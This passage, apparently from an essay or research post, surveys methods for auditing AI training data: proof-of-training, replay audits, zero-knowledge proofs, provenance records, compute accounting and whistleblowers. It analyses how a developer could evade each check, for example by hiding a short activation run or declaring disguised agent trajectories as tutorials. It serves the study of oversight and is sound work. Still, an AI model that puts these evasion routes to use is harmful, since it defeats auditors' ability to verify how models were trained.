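4. The auditor runs cheap tests on every segment between two checkpoints, and repeats the training for a few segments to see whether the result matches.

If $H$ is the hash function, $d_1, \ldots, d_a$ are the documents, $r$ is a random number the developer picks and $\circ$ joins two strings, the seed is:

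$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_a) \circ r\big)$$

Changing one character in one document changes the seed and therefore the order. If a developer invents a dataset after training, the order it requires won't fit the checkpoints.

The cheap tests rely on the fact that models briefly memorise what they have just read. For a document $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, the researchers measure memorisation as the average loss on held-out documents $d'$ minus the loss on $d$:

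$$M(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d'}\left[L(d', W)\right] - L(d, W)$$

This normally peaks at the first checkpoint after the model reads $d$. If the peak is missing, the developer probably didn't train on $d$ at that point. Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% as much computing power as the original training, not counting any retraining.

Choi and colleagues tried four kinds of false transcript on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters:

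| What the developer does | What happened in the tests |
|---|---|
| Joins the start of one training run to the end of another | The parameters jump at the join, and memorisation of earlier data stops abruptly |
| Hides the jump by averaging checkpoints | The averaged checkpoints lack the normal memorisation peaks |
| Declares data it did not train on | The memorisation test picked this up even when only 5% of a segment was missing |
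| Trains on extra data it did not declare | The memorisation test missed it, but retraining the right segment revealed it |

Undeclared agent trajectories would be extra data, the hardest of the four to catch. The auditor can't test whether a model memorised documents the auditor doesn't have. Retraining one segment exposed an addition of just 5% to its data, but the auditor has to choose the altered segment to retrain. A large addition changes the parameters unusually fast, which the auditor can detect, though a developer could mask this by skipping some declared data. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of data added to a few segments would escape detection. Their method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because nobody can hash that data in advance.

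### Replaying part of the run

Two systems from 2026 rely more heavily on replay. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where a customer pays another company to fine-tune a model. The company must commit to its checkpoints before it learns which parts of the run a committee will replay. Honest replays on different chips give slightly different numbers, so the researchers measured how much the gradients, which determine each update to the model, normally differ. The committee rejects anything outside that range.

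OVIG caught every attack in the intervals that the researchers replayed. One attack altered updates to push the model towards chosen wrong answers. It succeeded 86% of the time when it only had to pass a version of the 2023 memorisation test, and never when it had to pass OVIG. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it left out the 2023 method's retraining step, but it shows that the tests that need little compute are not enough.

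For a million-step run that trains a small part of a 4-billion-parameter model, Su and colleagues estimate that having five committee members replay 5% of the run adds 14.3% to the computation. Honest training fell outside the measured range less than 0.5% of the time under fixed settings, and at most 1.1% of the time when they reused the range for other data or chips. Even at 0.5%, an audit of 25 intervals would wrongly fail about 12% of honest runs. They saw no false rejections with the looser limit they used in the attack tests.

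In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a fingerprint of the model and the data at every update, link the records in a signed chain, and then replay about 1% of updates. In tests on models with up to 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer. The system detected undeclared additions that the 2023 tests missed, and it can also check whether a particular text was in the training data. But the fast version runs an obfuscated program on the developer's own machines and assumes that the developer can't forge or modify it, which I would not assume of a leading AI company.

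Sampling also has a weakness that better engineering won't remove. If the auditor replays a share $p$ of the run and the developer has altered $m$ pieces of it, the chance that the auditor misses them all is about:

$$(1 - p)^m$$

In the OVIG example, the committee replays 25 of 500 intervals. The chance that it misses every altered interval is about 7% if the developer altered 50 of the 500, but 95% if the developer altered only one. About 8.4 million tokens were enough to activate Kimi-Dev. At half a million tokens per update, that is only 17 updates, which would easily fit into one interval of 2,000 updates.

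So replay is good at catching a developer who secretly mixes trajectories in throughout training, but it can easily miss a short, hidden activation. An auditor could reduce that risk by always replaying the end of the run, where a developer would most likely put the activation.

### Zero-knowledge audits

These methods expose a great deal of confidential material to the auditor. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting someone prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the inputs. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues built an audit around such proofs in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024). The developer publishes hashes of its data and finished model, with a proof that training on that data produced that model. The auditor then chooses a test, and the developer runs it on the hidden data and proves that the result is correct. For a training-data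 audit, the test could be one of the text detectors.

The published costs and running times are for small models. Checking 1,020 flower photographs against a copyright holder's image cost $108. A more demanding audit of a film recommender, which required training it twice, cost $8,456. Proving a single training step on one image took 47.5 to 328 seconds, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. Liu and Sharma cite another system that takes just under a second per update for a network of 10 million parameters, but they consider such methods usually too slow to be practical.

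Others are more hopeful, including Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the natural place to start proving every training step is fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) instead defines proof of training for language models as a proof that a model reaches a claimed score on text the auditor chooses. This takes less computation than proving every step, and the amount doesn't depend on the length of training. Such a proof may be useful to a customer who wants to know that a model is well trained, but it doesn't show what the developer trained it on.

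### When the developer declares the disguised data

Suppose a developer hashes its retold episodes, trains on them and declares them as tutorials. The hashes match, the replay reproduces the checkpoints and the zero-knowledge proof is valid. The developer passes all three checks because it did train on the data it declared.

*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly assumes that the dataset is authentic, says that earlier work on proofs of training does the same, and puts developers who forge or freely choose the data outside its threat model. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues likewise say that their audit does not protect against manipulated data.

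The proofs are still useful because they prevent the developer from swapping the data later. If detectors improve, an auditor can examine the same corpus again in three years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests storing material securely for this purpose, since the prospect of later analysis might deter a developer who knows that today's checks are unreliable. The developer has to keep the data as well as the hashes, but ten trillion tokens of text take up only about 40 terabytes. But late discovery helps little if the agent has been in use for those three years.

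Replay also requires the developer to hand over the loss mask and the starting model, which the auditor needs to reproduce a segment and can't get from the text. Either could be why a model learns something from innocent-looking text. Replay also means that if the auditor trains a test model on a sample, the result applies to data the developer actually used.

### Following the production chain

The tutorials had to come from somewhere. To make them, the developer had to run a model in an environment, save what happened and run a model again to rewrite it. Each stage should leave provenance records that an auditor can demand:

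| Stage | Records | How an auditor can check them |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agent | Job logs, model calls, copies of the environment, tool and terminal logs | Rerun some of the episodes |
| Rewriting the trajectories | Source files, instructions, model version and settings, finished text | Generate some of the text again |
| Filtering and mixing | Code, discarded files, number of documents before and after | Run the code and compare the counts |
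| Buying data | Contract, invoice, delivered files, the seller's own records | Ask the seller |

Regenerating text looks like the most useful of these checks, though nobody appears to have tested it on disguised trajectories. Baker and colleagues think that the randomness that hardware introduces when a model generates text can be controlled with little overhead. An auditor could then run the declared model on the declared instructions and check whether it produces the declared tutorial. If the developer says it asked for a tutorial about date formats but actually gave the model a trajectory to retell, the texts won't match.

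If the developer instead declares that the model polished an existing draft, the auditor should ask where the draft came from and trace its origins back to something the developer didn't make. Baker and colleagues describe three acceptable origins for a sampled document: a position in a large public dataset, a third party that supplied it, or the program that generated it. They warn that each can be compromised. Someone can plant material in a public dataset, a supplier can lie, and a program can produce malicious data.

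*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties zero-knowledge proofs of training to records of where the data came from. This can stop a developer from changing a record later, but not from writing a false one in the first place. Missing records are also hard to interpret, because an honest company may well have lost the instructions for a corpus it made two years ago. They are good evidence only if a rule already required developers to keep them.

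### Accounting for computing power

A forged log is more convincing if nobody can compare it with anything. Compute accounting provides a comparison by measuring how much a developer's chips worked and checking whether the declared jobs explain it. One version in Baker and colleagues' report estimates the chip-hours that the declared jobs should have taken:

$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per hour} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

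Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the job achieves. If meters show many more active chip-hours than this, the developer has left something out.

A developer who ran agents for a month could relabel the work as customer service, but the auditor can ask to rerun parts of the claimed job. To pass, the developer needs real inputs and outputs from a job that took about as much computing power as the hidden work. It could cheat by listing the same job twice or by submitting code padded with useless calculations that it never ran. Duplicates are fairly easy to spot, but Baker and colleagues consider padded code harder to detect.

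The bigger problem is that making disguised trajectories takes little computing power. Suppose a 32-billion-parameter model generates 15 billion tokens of trajectories, the amount of mid-training data that gave AgentFounder its first gains, and then writes an equally long retelling. At two operations per parameter per token:

$$2 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{10}) \times 2 \approx 1.9 \times 10^{21}$$

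That would take about 5,300 chip-hours on H100 chips running at 10% of peak speed. Pre-training the same model on 10 trillion tokens at 40% utilisation would take about 1.3 million, so the hidden work would add 0.4%, too little for any accounting method with realistic error margins to detect. Eight chips in a rented office could also do the job in four weeks, whereas Baker and colleagues designed their system to oversee thousands of chips running for months.

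Compute accounting is better suited to finding undeclared training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training transcript that explains each snapshot. The rules could cover the kind of training data or the share of training that used reinforcement learning. Shavit acknowledges that the scheme would miss older chips without the necessary security features, as well as small training runs, which could include a small activation run.

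Rules that restrict training but not inference (running a finished model) would not stop developers from producing trajectories, because running an agent is inference. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a way to verify that a data centre does no frontier training while still allowing inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes recomputing a data centre's outputs to stop a developer from smuggling out trajectories for reinforcement learning. Recomputing could help with secret transfers, but a developer with a legitimate agent or tool product can send the same records out openly.

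### Data bought elsewhere or collected earlier

A developer can avoid most of these records by buying finished tutorials from a contractor that ran the agents and did the rewriting. The developer may not even know the tutorials came from agent runs. An auditor therefore needs access to the seller's records, not just a contract for "programming tutorials". Payment records can also help, since a price far above the going rate for tutorials would need explaining. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits only as a supplement because companies can forge documents, though forgery is harder when staff have a safe way to report it.

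Trajectories can also come from customers. A company that sells a coding tool receives daily records of people and models working together, so it may never need to run a separate job to generate trajectories. The auditor would have to trace how those records moved from the product to the training corpus.

Data from before the rule is even harder to trace. AgentFounder's developers reworked trajectories left over from earlier training, and many companies presumably have similar stores with poor records. A regulator could require developers to hash all the data they hold on the day the rule takes effect. This would stop them from passing off new trajectories as old ones, though it wouldn't show where the old data came from. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring public datasets to be fairly old, which would make it impractical to plant material in them, but they admit that the lack of recent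 data would make models worse.

### Inspections, interviews and whistleblowers

The major reports on verifying AI agreements mostly deal with agreements between rival governments, which are harder to verify than a company's compliance with domestic law. The reports differ on how much verification can rely on people. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for many kinds of claims. They also think that most verification technology isn't ready, but that physical inspections can often substitute for it.

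Baker and colleagues agree that these methods are simple, have precedents and could start soon, but say their reliability is unclear. Reliability depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Gemini, and warn that automation could shrink such teams.

Disguising trajectories takes far fewer people than building a frontier model. If, for illustration, each person who knows has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that someone does is 64% with 50 people and 10% with five. Some of those involved may also see nothing to report. An engineer who turns logs into tutorials might think the aim is to save training costs, as it often is.

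Baker and colleagues suggest that employees could confidentially read some of what their employer has told the verifier. An engineer who sees "programming tutorials" in the declaration, and remembers making them from agent logs, would know that the declaration had left something out. If the engineer then hands over a file, the auditor can check its hash against the committed data to establish whether the developer trained on it. Baker and colleagues also recommend regular in-person meetings, anonymous reporting and financial rewards.

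Interviews can reach people who would never volunteer information. Several employees may also struggle to tell the same false story about why a dataset exists. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* combines interviews with audits of documents and training transcripts, and possibly reviews of code, so the interviewer can check answers against records.

All of these checks reduce confidentiality. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that states can't yet verify compliance with rules about computing in data centres, but could within about five years of serious effort. Much of their plan is meant to protect secrets, including a data centre that both sides have checked and that runs only agreed tests. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* similarly proposes examining random samples of evidence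 in rooms with no outside connection. An article on Lawfare explains that automated checks are appealing because both sides can inspect a program to make sure it retains nothing it doesn't need, whereas a human inspector remembers what they saw. It describes a demonstration of mutually inspected code by OpenMined, a non-profit, with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic.

A program like that could search a corpus for a file or rerun a rewriting job without revealing the rest of the data. It would be much less useful for working out why the developer wanted the text rewritten. That probably requires a human inspector with access to internal messages and staff, and a company has good reasons to resist such access even when it has done nothing wrong.
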